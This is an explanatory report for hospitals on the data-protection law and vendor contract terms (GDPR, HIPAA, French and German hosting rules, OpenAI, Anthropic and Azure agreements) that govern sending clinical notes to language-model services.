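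A vendor needs the hospital's written authorisation to use subcontractors. Most large vendors ask for a general authorisation, under which they must announce new subcontractors and give the customer a chance to object. If a record-software company switches its drafting tool to a model that another firm runs, that firm becomes a new subcontractor, and the company should tell the hospital before any notes go to that firm. Article 28 does not require an announcement if the firm already running the model replaces one version with the next.

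The hospital remains the controller even when it has little influence over the product, as at Groningen. The EDPB accepts that a processor may offer a standard service, but expects the controller to understand the service and make the final decision to approve it. A supplier's refusal to provide information is therefore a poor defence for the hospital.

### When the vendor becomes a controller

A company is a controller if it in fact decides why and how personal data is used, whatever the contract calls it. Under EDPB guidelines finalised in 2021, processors may decide technical details, such as which software to run, but only the controller may decide which data is used, whose it is, how long it is used and who may see it. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts making the controller's decisions for itself counts as a controller for that use.

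A vendor that trains its general-purpose model on a hospital's notes is pursuing its own purpose, so it needs its own legal basis and its own exception under Article 9. Commercial interest can be a legal basis under Article 6, but it is not one of the ten Article 9 exceptions. Unless national law provides otherwise, the vendor would need explicit consent from every patient. The hospital would also need a lawful ground for giving the records to a separate controller.

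Abuse monitoring is harder to classify. A vendor can argue that storing prompts for 30 days helps keep the service secure, and that the hospital instructed it to do so by signing the contract. A regulator could reply that the vendor does it to enforce its own rules, picks the retention period and decides which of its staff read the text. The regulator's argument seems stronger when the monitoring looks for breaches of the vendor's usage policy, because the hospital would not otherwise have asked for it. A setting that keeps notes out of the monitoring store avoids most of the problem.

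Vague contracts create the same risk. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the European Commission's licence for Microsoft 365 did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft would collect and for what purposes. The Commission and Microsoft changed their contract and settings, and the EDPS closed the case in July 2025. A hospital has less bargaining power than the Commission, but it can also ask a supplier to list the personal data it will collect and the purposes.

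### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to create a high risk for people, and lists large-scale use of health data as an example. A hospital-wide model would almost always need an assessment. A single doctor's practice may not, because the GDPR's preamble does not count one doctor's use of patient data as large-scale.

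The data protection impact assessment describes the planned use and its purpose, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks to patients and the measures to reduce them. The hospital must consult its data protection officer if it has one. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the hospital must consult the supervisory authority before the use begins.

Two GDPR rules apply when a hospital changes model versions, although the regulation does not mention versions. The hospital must review its data protection impact assessment when the risk changes, for example if the new version comes with longer data retention or runs in another country. Personal data must also be accurate. If a model adds up a patient's doses wrongly and the error reaches the chart, the hospital holds inaccurate personal data. European hospitals therefore have a data-protection reason to retest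 each new version, which HIPAA's Security Rule probably does not give American hospitals.

### When coded notes count as personal data

Hospitals often replace names with codes before sending notes outside the hospital. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation if the hospital keeps the key separately and securely. For years lawyers disagreed about whether coded data was still personal data for a recipient who did not have the key. The Court of Justice addressed the question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025.

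The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each commenter's name. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution*, the SRB had filtered, categorised and generalised the comments before passing them on. Deloitte could not see the registration data and did not know whether a comment came from one person or several.

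The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data is always personal data because somebody can link it back. Under its judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, the comments were still personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the people who wrote them by other means, such as cross-checking the comments against other information. The risk of identification has to be insignificant in practice, given the cost, time and technology required. The case concerned the separate data protection law for EU institutions, but the Court reads the definition of personal data in the same way under the GDPR.

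This is of limited help to a hospital, which normally keeps the key, so the notes remain personal data for the hospital, with all the duties that follow. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), adds that the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects their data, whether or not the data is personal for the recipient. A hospital must therefore tell patients about a model vendor even if the vendor cannot identify them.

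Clinical notes are also less likely to meet the Court's conditions than the comments Deloitte received. The SRB had merged similar comments into general points, but a clinical note is a detailed account of one person's life, and a model needs most of that detail to write a useful summary. Even if coded notes are not personal data for the vendor, the Court would treat them as personal if the vendor passed them to another company that can identify the patients. This would apply to both the transfer and the other company's later use of the notes.

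The judgment did not settle whether a hospital needs a data processing agreement with a vendor for whom the notes are not personal data, or whether the rules on transfers abroad apply to the notes. The cautious answer to both is yes, because the notes are personal data for the hospital and the vendor is working on its behalf.

### A note without HIPAA's 18 identifiers

Suppose a Dutch hospital has this note: "Anna de Boer, born 2 May 1978, a sheep farmer from Ruinen, came in on 3 March 2025 with Q fever affecting a heart valve. Her twin sister had the same operation here in 2023. Dr Visser operated." The hospital removes everything on HIPAA's safe-harbor list, which leaves: "A 46-year-old sheep farmer came in during 2025 with Q fever affecting a heart valve. Her twin sister had the same operation here in 2023. Dr Visser operated."

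In the United States, this version would probably count as de-identified, and the hospital could then send it to any company without a contract.

Under the GDPR, the shortened note is still personal data for the hospital, because the hospital keeps the original chart and a member of staff could find the patient within minutes by searching for Dr Visser's valve operations in 2025. Whether it is also personal data for the vendor depends on what else the vendor can find out. The vendor knows which hospital sent the note, and a local newspaper may have written about twin farmers who needed the same rare operation. The vendor would have to show that the chance of anyone there identifying the patient was insignificant, which becomes harder as models get better at searching the web.

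The note also contains personal data about Dr Visser, whose name HIPAA lets the hospital leave in. The Court of Justice has held that an examiner's comments on an exam script relate to the examiner as well as the candidate, and a doctor's written judgement about a patient seems similar.

Removing the identifiers reduces the harm if the text leaks, and authorities count it as a security measure. The hospital still needs a legal basis, an Article 9 exception and, on the cautious view, a DPA. It should also be wary of an American contract that lets the vendor use "de-identified" data freely, because text that meets HIPAA's definition may still be personal data in Europe.

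### Personal data inside the model

A model may itself contain personal data if it memorised some of its training text. The data protection authority in Hamburg argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because its weights hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. Five months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) took a stricter view. It treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or that a query could produce such data, even by accident. Authorities decide this case by case, using the developer's documents and evidence such as tests of how well the model resists attacks.

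The opinion affects hospitals in two ways, the first of which concerns models trained by other companies. If a model still contains personal data, authorities should consider whether the organisation using it made an appropriate check that the developer had trained it lawfully. The check might cover the source of the data and whether a court or authority has found an infringement, and it should be more thorough for riskier uses. A hospital cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so it would ask the vendor for documents, look up enforcement decisions and keep a record of both.

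If a vendor trains or fine-tunes a model on the hospital's own notes, the new model may contain patients' data. Deleting the notes would then not be enough to remove that data from the vendor's systems. The opinion gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a hospital that wants to call such a model anonymous has to justify that with its own tests.

### Sending notes to the United States

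The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. Letting someone in another country read data over a network counts as a transfer, even if the data is stored in Europe. Transfers are simplest when the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects personal data well enough.

After complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice annulled two such arrangements with the United States, Safe Harbour (unrelated to HIPAA's safe harbor) in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in July 2020 (Wery, 2020, *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !*). In both cases, the Court's main concern was that US intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data and that Europeans had no effective remedy.

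The third, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. American companies join by certifying each year that they follow its principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that do not follow them. The US government set up a Data Protection Review Court for complaints about surveillance. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Organisations outside the jurisdiction of both the FTC and the US Department of Transportation cannot join, which excludes many American universities and non-profit hospitals. A European hospital that shares notes with such a partner needs another legal route for the transfer.

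Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Framework. He argued that the review court is not independent and that US agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected the challenge on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). It judged the Framework on the facts as they stood in July 2023, so it did not consider later changes in Washington. Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

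One of those later changes is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld President Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner without cause. The Framework, however, refers explicitly to the agency's independence. The campaign group Schrems founded, noyb, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. The EDPB asked the European Commission in July to review the Framework, and Schrems was preparing a new challenge in August 2026. EU and US officials told Duball's conference audience that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises.

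The alternative for most hospitals is standard contractual clauses, which the European Commission wrote and the sender and recipient both sign. The sender must also check that the law in the recipient's country does not undermine the clauses. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said in November that the Slaughter ruling does not affect the clauses, because other institutions enforce them. She is right about the ruling, but if the Court of Justice accepted Latombe's surveillance arguments against the Framework, the same surveillance would also be a problem for data sent under the clauses.

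Encryption would not solve the problem for a language model, because the vendor has to read the prompt in unencrypted form. In its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB could not think of any technical measure that would work when a cloud company has to read unencrypted data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access. A hospital that relies on American servers should therefore have a plan for moving its traffic to European ones.

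### American companies with European servers

Hosting a model in Europe avoids routinely sending patient data out of Europe, but may not put the data out of reach of the US government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, wherever it stores it. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not a sufficient reason to disclose data unless an international agreement supports it. A company could therefore be unable to comply with both laws. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

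Critics conclude that European health data should not be in American hands at all. Defenders of the cloud companies reply that American orders to hand over data are rare, usually concern criminal suspects and can be contested in court. French judges have looked at the safeguards in each case. In March 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to stop the booking site Doctolib from hosting vaccination appointments with Amazon's European subsidiary. The court relied on three safeguards: a separate French company held the encryption key, the data did not include medical reasons for the appointments, and Doctolib deleted it within three months. A hospital sending full notes to a model could not offer the first two, but it could have the data deleted very quickly.

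### French and German rules on hosting

Article 9 lets countries add their own conditions for health data, and these often settle where a hospital can run a model.

In France, a company that hosts health data from patient care on someone else's behalf needs an HDS certificate that covers the services it provides. Independent auditors issue the certificate, which builds on the international security standard ISO 27001. The current rules, from 2024, require hosts to store the data in the European Economic Area and to tell customers about any access from outside it. American ownership does not disqualify a company, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have obtained certificates. SecNumCloud, a more demanding French security label, does require protection from foreign law, but hospitals do not generally need it.

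French regulations are less clear about whether a vendor whose model stores nothing is "hosting" health data. They exempt companies that receive such data briefly to enter, format or digitise it, and a vendor with zero data retention could argue that drafting a letter is similar. But drafting involves more than formatting, and features that save files or conversations clearly go beyond the exemption, so a French hospital is safer with a certified host.

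In Germany, under section 393 of Book V of the Social Code, health care providers and statutory health insurers may process health data in the cloud only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, in a country that German law treats as equivalent, or in a country with an adequacy decision. The organisation processing the data must also have an establishment in Germany. Section 393 does not accept standard contractual clauses as a substitute for an adequacy decision, so losing the Data Privacy Framework would matter more in Germany than elsewhere, where a hospital could try to rely on those clauses.

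The same section requires an attestation under C5, a catalogue of security criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Since July 2025 this has generally had to be a "type 2" report, in which an auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, rather than a "type 1" report, which covers only their design at one point in time. The report covers named services, so a hospital should check that these include both the model service and the cloud platform it runs on.

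German doctors who reveal a patient's secret without authority also face up to a year in prison or a fine under Section 203 of the Criminal Code. Since 2017 doctors may share secrets with outside service providers as far as the service requires, but they must bind the provider to secrecy. A DPA without this undertaking can satisfy the GDPR and still leave the doctor open to prosecution. Some German states set further limits in their hospital laws.

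### British rules and AI scribes

The UK GDPR requires the same two permissions, contract terms and impact assessment as the EU GDPR. Data can flow freely from the EU to Britain because the European Commission renewed its adequacy decisions for six years in December 2025. Transfers from Britain to certified American companies rely on a "data bridge" that extends the Data Privacy Framework.

British hospitals must also respect the common-law duty of confidentiality. The law treats consent as implied when information is shared for a patient's own care and the patient would reasonably expect the sharing. Research teams in England and Wales that want identifiable notes without consent usually need approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which is given on the advice of an independent group. As with an American waiver, a team that later adds a commercial model should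 check whether the approval still covers the study.

NHS England published guidance in April 2025 on ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. Under this guidance, organisations should complete an impact assessment, inform patients and make sure that clinicians check the output before it enters the record. Each tool should also meet the NHS's clinical safety standards, under which both the manufacturer and the hospital keep a hazard log and a documented safety case. A tool that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be a medical device, which the manufacturer must register with the British regulator.

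The safety standards go further than data protection law on model versions. The manufacturer has to reassess the hazards when it changes the product, and the hospital has to consider what the change means for its own safety case. If a supplier moved its AI scribe to a new model that misheard drug names more often, the hospital would have a formal process for catching the problem, even if the data stayed on the same server.

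### The European Health Data Space

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025 and will apply in stages. From March 2029, hospitals and other holders will have to make many kinds of health data available for research and other approved purposes, including training and testing AI systems. Patients will be able to opt out. Also from March 2029, patient summaries and prescriptions must be exchangeable between countries, and discharge reports must be from March 2031.

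A researcher will apply to a national health data access body for a permit and then work on the data inside a secure computing environment. The researcher may take out only results that contain no personal data, so sending notes to an outside company's model in an ordinary request would break this rule unless the notes were anonymous. Projects will probably have to use models that run inside the environment. These could be open-weight models, which anyone can download, or a vendor's service that the environment's operator has brought within its controls.

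### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. For health data, the most important change was a new definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. Supporters could say this would write *EDPS v SRB* into law. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that it would go further than the Court had and significantly narrow the protection of coded data.

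EU governments sided with the critics in their common position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. It would also let developers use sensitive data to train AI models under new safeguards. noyb called the AI provisions a huge loophole. For a hospital, these provisions would matter most in negotiations over training, because they could give a vendor the Article 9 exception it now lacks.

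This part of the package is not yet law. The European Parliament approved the separate changes to the EU's AI Act in June 2026, but by late October it had not agreed a position on the GDPR. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Once the Parliament has a position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council. Until they do, a hospital that codes its notes has to apply the Court's test to each recipient separately.

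## What the vendors' agreements promise

HIPAA sets no maximum retention period and has no process for approving products, and under the GDPR the hospital is expected to give its own instructions. How a vendor handles a patient's note therefore depends mostly on the vendor's documents, usually several. The BAA refers to an implementation guide, which refers to web pages that list the covered features and retention periods. OpenAI treats its guide as part of the BAA and reserves the right to revise it, so the terms can change without a new signature. A hospital should keep a dated copy of each document with its approval.

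### OpenAI's conditions for patient data

OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), in the version of 9 July, lets customers send PHI to the API only if their BAA names the API and their account has "modified retention". That name covers four different settings:

- Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep prompts or replies after it has answered, provided the customer uses a feature that supports the setting.
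- Under modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI keeps customer content out of its monitoring logs, but features such as file storage may still save it.
- Under safety retention, OpenAI logs content only if its classifiers detect a possible breach of its rules or the law requires it. Its staff may then read that content.
- Under "eyes off", OpenAI logs content, but its staff do not read it unless the law requires them to. OpenAI has since renamed this setting private retention.

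Unless the hospital has signed separate retention terms, OpenAI may choose which retention setting applies. Two hospitals could both correctly report a BAA with modified retention, even if OpenAI logs nothing for one and lets reviewers read flagged notes from the other. The approval file should therefore name the setting.

The setting must also be active in every project that handles PHI. A customer's account can contain several projects, and an administrator can switch the controls off for a single project, according to OpenAI's data-controls page from November 2026. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for sending PHI only through projects where the setting is on. A hospital can help ensure this by configuring a gateway to use only the credentials of approved projects.

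OpenAI also limits which endpoints customers may use with PHI. An endpoint is an address to which a program sends a particular kind of request, such as a question or a file upload. OpenAI's list from November 2026 names 23 permitted endpoints, including some that have to store data to work. They store it even for customers with zero data retention. If a research team with this setting uploads 5,000 notes as a file and runs them as a batch job, the notes stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them, and the BAA allows this.

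Under zero data retention, OpenAI ignores any instruction to save replies sent through its main interface for new applications. Under modified abuse monitoring, it normally saves them for 30 days unless the program is set not to save them.

The list omits some endpoints, including the one for conversations, which stores a running dialogue until the customer deletes it. Hospitals should treat any endpoint not on the list as forbidden for PHI and block it at the gateway.

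OpenAI's pages are harder to reconcile for hospitals that use the safety retention or private retention settings. The data-controls page lists only three endpoints as eligible for those settings, and file uploads and batch jobs are not among them, but the HIPAA list includes both. A hospital that runs batches of notes overnight should get a written answer from OpenAI about which page applies before it accepts either setting.

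OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps flagged images for manual review, even under zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that US law requires the company to report such material. A paediatric or forensic service should consider what would happen if the scanner flagged a legitimate clinical photograph.

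The BAA does not cover web search with live internet access. It can cover a version that searches only OpenAI's stored copy of the web, if both the project and the organisation have zero data retention.

A separate rule covers the labels from OpenAI's safety classifiers. In March 2026, OpenAI's version of the guide let the company keep these labels indefinitely and promised that they would contain no customer content. The July version drops "indefinitely" but sets no time limit, and it still defines the labels as excluding customer content and summaries of it. If the labels point to persistent or serious violations, OpenAI may withdraw the retention setting and end the BAA on notice, and the hospital must then stop sending PHI. A hospital that relies on the API for discharge letters therefore needs another way to produce them.

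Customers can also ask OpenAI to keep data in a region, at a surcharge of 10% for newer models. For the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI can both store data and run the model in the region. For Britain and six other countries, it stores the data locally but may process it elsewhere, so a British hospital that selects the British region may still have its notes processed abroad. The commitment also does not cover metadata or the templates that set the format of an answer.

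### How OpenAI's conditions changed

OpenAI's earlier healthcare addendum, apparently from November 2024 judging by its version number, was much stricter about storage. It allowed PHI only in ChatGPT Enterprise and what it called the Zero Retention API. It expressly barred API endpoints that did not support zero retention, which ruled out file uploads and batch jobs.

By 8 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) had posted a list of 21 endpoints that customers could use for PHI even if OpenAI kept the data, as long as the account had zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring. The March guide kept those two settings, and the July guide added the other two, one of which lets staff read flagged content. The July guide also changed the definition of zero data retention from not saving content "to disk" to not retaining it. The change may reflect OpenAI's prompt cache, which can last up to 24 hours.

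The new terms allow more copies of patients' notes than the old ones did, so patients may be worse off by that comparison. But HIPAA never required zero retention, a vendor under a BAA must protect what it keeps, and hospitals gained useful features. Because the terms of OpenAI's BAA have changed over the years, a hospital that signed the 2024 text should check whether it has since accepted newer terms. If not, its contract may forbid file uploads that OpenAI's website now permits.

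Agreements have also become easier to get. In June 2026 OpenAI asked API customers to email a description of their company and intended use. By November, an administrator could accept a standard BAA in the account settings if the organisation had an established history of using the API. The customer can't switch the HIPAA setting off afterwards. OpenAI warns that accepting the agreement does not by itself make an application compliant.

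The terms for ChatGPT workspaces have changed just as fast. In March, OpenAI told customers to keep PHI out of web search because queries could reach outside search companies. By November, its healthcare workspaces searched OpenAI's own index, and the BAA covered the feature. In July the guide excluded the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the November list includes it. Unlike with the API, OpenAI keeps workspace conversations for as long as the contract runs, unless a user deletes them or the hospital sets a shorter period.

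### Zero retention with a copy in the hospital's own storage

OpenAI has begun to offer a version of zero data retention that stores a record, but not on OpenAI's servers. The company argues that checking requests one at a time misses some misuse that is visible only across many requests. It therefore uses private safety processing, in which software examines related requests together and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any problem it finds, but no text.

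*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a September 2026 blog post by the consultancy Convective, follows OpenAI's technical guide in describing how some prompts and replies are stored. A classifier or a sampling rule selects a request. The system encrypts the prompt and reply and stores them for 30 days in storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The customer must not set that storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is.

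This means a hospital will have some patients' notes stored in one more place that it has to secure, include in its risk analysis and account for when asked where a patient's data is. Convective also points out that OpenAI's promise concerns its personnel, while software still processes the text.

### Anthropic's two arrangements

Anthropic offers two alternative arrangements for its API. Under zero data retention, it does not store prompts or replies after answering. Under the HIPAA-ready API, it signs a BAA and protects PHI with encryption, access controls and audit logs, but may retain data. According to Anthropic's page from late November 2026, customers with PHI use the HIPAA-ready API and do not also need zero data retention.

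The HIPAA setting applies to a whole organisation (one customer account), and no administrator can undo it. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate organisation for work that doesn't involve PHI.

In practice, zero data retention and the HIPAA-ready API may leave similar records, because Anthropic does not keep conversations by default for most models. They differ more in how they handle unsupported features. With zero data retention, the request succeeds and the feature stores whatever it normally stores. The HIPAA-ready API rejects the request with error code 400 and a message that names the feature, so the programmer can remove it and try again. This check doesn't block a few tools that run on the customer's own computers, including the one that lets Claude operate a web browser, even though the arrangement doesn't cover them.

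Both arrangements cover ordinary messages, PDF files sent inside a message, prompt caching and web search. Only zero data retention covers the automatic shortening of long conversations and web fetch, which reads a page at a given address. Neither covers batch jobs, stored files or code execution on Anthropic's servers.

These lists differ from OpenAI's. The research team with 5,000 notes could send them to OpenAI as one batch, but on Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API it would have to send each note as an ordinary request. Anthropic's BAA covers live web search by the model, but OpenAI's does not. A hospital that switches vendors therefore has to review its software as well as its contract.

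Even in a covered request, Anthropic bars PHI from the field names, lists of permitted values and text patterns in templates that fix the form of an answer. Anthropic also expects no PHI in workspace names, staff details, billing data or support tickets, and OpenAI has similar rules. Support tickets are probably the easiest place to make a mistake, since an engineer reporting a failed request will want to attach a screenshot of it.

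Under either arrangement, Anthropic can still keep conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. Clinical notes describe overdoses, assaults and dangerous infections, so a hospital should ask how often the systems flag clinical text and whether Anthropic tells the customer when they do. Anthropic also requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts that rule with OpenAI's plan to serve its own advanced models without keeping data.

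### When and how the hospital signed

The date of an Anthropic agreement affects what it covers. A BAA that a hospital signed for the API before 2 December 2025 does not cover Claude Enterprise, the workspace for staff, according to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*. According to Anthropic's list from November, prompt caching, web search and several other API features are covered only under versions of the BAA that customers accepted after 1 April 2026.

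The BAA also covers only the single organisation that accepted it, which matters when several institutions share a project.

Researchers may use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a folder of patient data, but the API's HIPAA setting does not cover it. It is eligible for coverage under the BAA when staff sign in through a Claude Enterprise account with an additional HIPAA configuration, or through accounts with zero data retention. Anthropic says the Enterprise configuration works only when Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, and it lists use through a gateway as not covered. A hospital whose security policy sends all model traffic through a gateway could therefore take Claude Code outside the BAA.

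### Access through Microsoft, Amazon and Google

A hospital can contract with a cloud provider instead of the model's developer. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft is the processor, and Microsoft's BAA applies. The customer has to apply to switch off the storage and human review of suspicious prompts. Microsoft accepts applications from managed customers, generally those with a Microsoft account team, so a small clinic may not qualify.

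On its abuse-monitoring page (July 2025 version), Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately when a customer opts out of human review. Microsoft notifies the customer of suspected abuse and advises being ready to respond to avoid losing the service. The hospital therefore needs someone who reads those notices and can look up the requests in its own logs.

Data terms can differ for particular features and previews. Batch jobs and saved message histories store data on both Azure and OpenAI's own API. For previews of its generative AI services, Microsoft reserves the right to store customers' data to look for abuse, and lets authorised staff review flagged material unless the documents for that preview rule it out. Features that rely on Bing search fall under Microsoft's general services agreement and privacy statement. These terms are poor for PHI, so a hospital should not use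 previews with patient data unless Microsoft confirms better ones.

Customers can also run a model from Azure's catalogue on dedicated virtual machines that they manage themselves. Microsoft applies Azure's ordinary privacy and security commitments to this arrangement. Managing the machines gives the hospital more control but also more of the security work.

The rules for Claude on Azure differ from those for GPT. Anthropic is the processor for Claude, so a hospital needs a BAA with Anthropic and a HIPAA configuration on its Azure subscription. A hospital that already has Microsoft's BAA could easily assume, wrongly, that it covers every model Azure offers.

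Google's cloud offers two versions of Claude, one managed by Google and the other by Anthropic. Each company is the data processor for the version it manages. Anthropic offers zero data retention on its version, but it lists only its own API and Foundry as HIPAA-ready. On Amazon's cloud, a hospital should send PHI to Claude only through Bedrock, under Amazon's BAA.

*BAAs With OpenAI, Anthropic, and AWS Bedrock*, a blog post by the software company Taction Software, notes that Amazon and Google both offer BAAs but that their coverage differs by feature and configuration. According to the companies' 2025 documentation, Bedrock did not store prompts or replies by default. Google could log prompts for up to 30 days when its systems suspected abuse, though customers could ask for an exemption. Those defaults no longer hold for every model, because Anthropic now requires 30-day retention for Covered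 Models on both clouds. The data still stays in the cloud provider's environment.

| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API | OpenAI models on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the documents | July to November 2026 | November 2026 | July 2025 to August 2026 |
| BAA route | Standard BAA in account settings, or through OpenAI's staff | Standard BAA in account settings, or through sales staff | Microsoft's BAA |
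| Default retention | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days, plus whatever features store | No prompts or replies, except 30 days for Covered Models | No text from automated checks, but a sample for review after signs of abuse |
| Lowest retention | Zero data retention | Anthropic's separate zero data retention arrangement | Modified monitoring, without storage for monitoring or human review |
| Features excluded for PHI | Live web search and any endpoint not on the HIPAA list | Batch jobs, stored files, code execution, web fetch and others | Check each preview, since its terms may allow storage and review |
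| Training use | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Only with permission |
| Exceptions | Suspected child-abuse images, flagged content under safety retention, legal duties | Flagged content for up to two years, legal duties | Batch jobs, saved message histories and other features that store data |

### Clauses worth negotiating

A hospital that accepts a standard BAA in the account settings accepts its terms unchanged. Anthropic says customers cannot modify that version, and it refers those who need different terms to its sales staff. OpenAI also arranges custom BAAs outside the self-service process.

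Two OpenAI contracts illustrate gaps in the standard wording. One is the 2024 healthcare addendum, which includes the full text of a BAA. OpenAI now uses a newer addendum, so a hospital should compare these clauses with its own copy. The other is the data processing addendum, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and serves as OpenAI's DPA under the GDPR (OpenAI, 2025).

The 2024 BAA lets OpenAI use PHI to provide the service, for its own management and administration, and as the law otherwise permits. It contains no explicit right to de-identify patients' notes and reuse them, but the permission for other lawful uses is broad, so a hospital that wants to rule out reuse should add a sentence saying so. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) warns that many AI companies' BAAs now include permission to de-identify data or combine it with other customers' data. The law firm also advises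 against training models on PHI outside a closed system built by or for the hospital.

Under the BAA, subcontractors must follow the same restrictions as OpenAI, but the hospital has no say in who they are. The DPA gives it a limited say. OpenAI announces a new subcontractor, and the hospital has 30 days to object. If the two sides can't agree within another 30 days, either may end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds fees paid in advance. The hospital's real power is to leave, which helps little if it has no other model ready. It should at least subscribe to the email notices, because OpenAI may otherwise announce a change in a blog post.

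The BAA requires breach notice "promptly" and the DPA "without undue delay", but neither sets a number of days. A European hospital facing the GDPR's 72-hour limit has good reason to ask for a fixed deadline of a day or two.

The agreements also differ on audit rights. The BAA gives the US health department, but not the hospital, access to OpenAI's records. The DPA allows one audit a year, at the hospital's expense and only where necessary, and lets OpenAI supply a summary of audit reports instead where the law permits. Few hospitals could usefully inspect a model company's servers, so it might be better to request the full reports and written answers to questions about the retention setting on the hospital's own account.

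When the BAA ends, OpenAI certifies that it has returned or destroyed all PHI only if the hospital asks in writing. The BAA sets no deadline, but the hospital can negotiate one and ask that it cover backups.

The 2024 addendum caps OpenAI's liability at $1 million or three times what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A hospital that spends $200,000 a year could recover at most $1 million. If a breach exposed 50,000 patients' notes, that would come to $20 per patient for notification letters, legal fees and compensation. The clause sets no equivalent cap for the hospital. Vendors can reasonably want to keep one careless customer from bankrupting them over a cheap service, but a hospital that sends all its patients' notes should negotiate a higher cap for breaches or insure the difference.

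Some clauses move duties to the hospital and are easier to miss. In the BAA, the parties agree that everything the hospital sends is the minimum necessary. If a tool sends an entire chart to answer a question about a knee, the hospital has already agreed that the entire chart was needed. The addendum also requires the customer to test the service's accuracy for its own uses and to let only qualified people use the output in health care.

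The DPA poses a similar risk for European hospitals. It treats the settings in OpenAI's tools as the customer's documented instructions, so a programmer who leaves storage switched on has legally instructed OpenAI to store the notes. Its schedule also states that the customer does not intend to send sensitive data, except where a user happens to include some in free text. The schedule lists employees, customers and suppliers among the people concerned, but not patients. Article 28 of the GDPR requires the contract to describe the types of data and the people they concern, so a hospital that sends clinical notes every day should have the schedule rewritten to include patients and their health data.

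### Checking whether vendors keep these promises

A signed contract gives the hospital a claim if the vendor breaks a promise, but the hospital may never find out about it. The hospital cannot see the vendor's monitoring logs, so it cannot directly check whether they contain its patients' notes.

A programmer can test a few things directly. One test is to send OpenAI a request containing an invented note, with storage switched on, and then try to retrieve the reply. If zero data retention is active, the reply should not be there. On Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API, a request that uses code execution should fail. Both tests are worth repeating after any change to the account, but they don't cover monitoring logs or who can read them.

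Technical controls can reduce how much the hospital must rely on the vendor's promises. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes encryption in storage and in transit, and a service that lets customers hold their own encryption keys. These keys protect data stored by product features, such as uploaded files, but not the prompt while the model processes it.

Hospitals rely on outside auditors for the rest. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add confidentiality, privacy, availability and the accuracy of its processing. As with Germany's C5, a type 2 report is stronger evidence than a type 1. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company manages information security in line with an international standard.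 The certifying body normally checks the company every year and renews the certificate every three years.

Unlike a contract, these audits provide evidence of what a company does. An auditor can examine who had access to a log store and whether the company removed that access when people left. But auditors work from samples and from the controls the company has described, so they don't normally check whether one hospital's project has the right retention setting. A SOC 2 report may also leave out subcontractors, including the cloud company whose machines run the model. Neither kind of audit measures whether the model writes accurate summaries.

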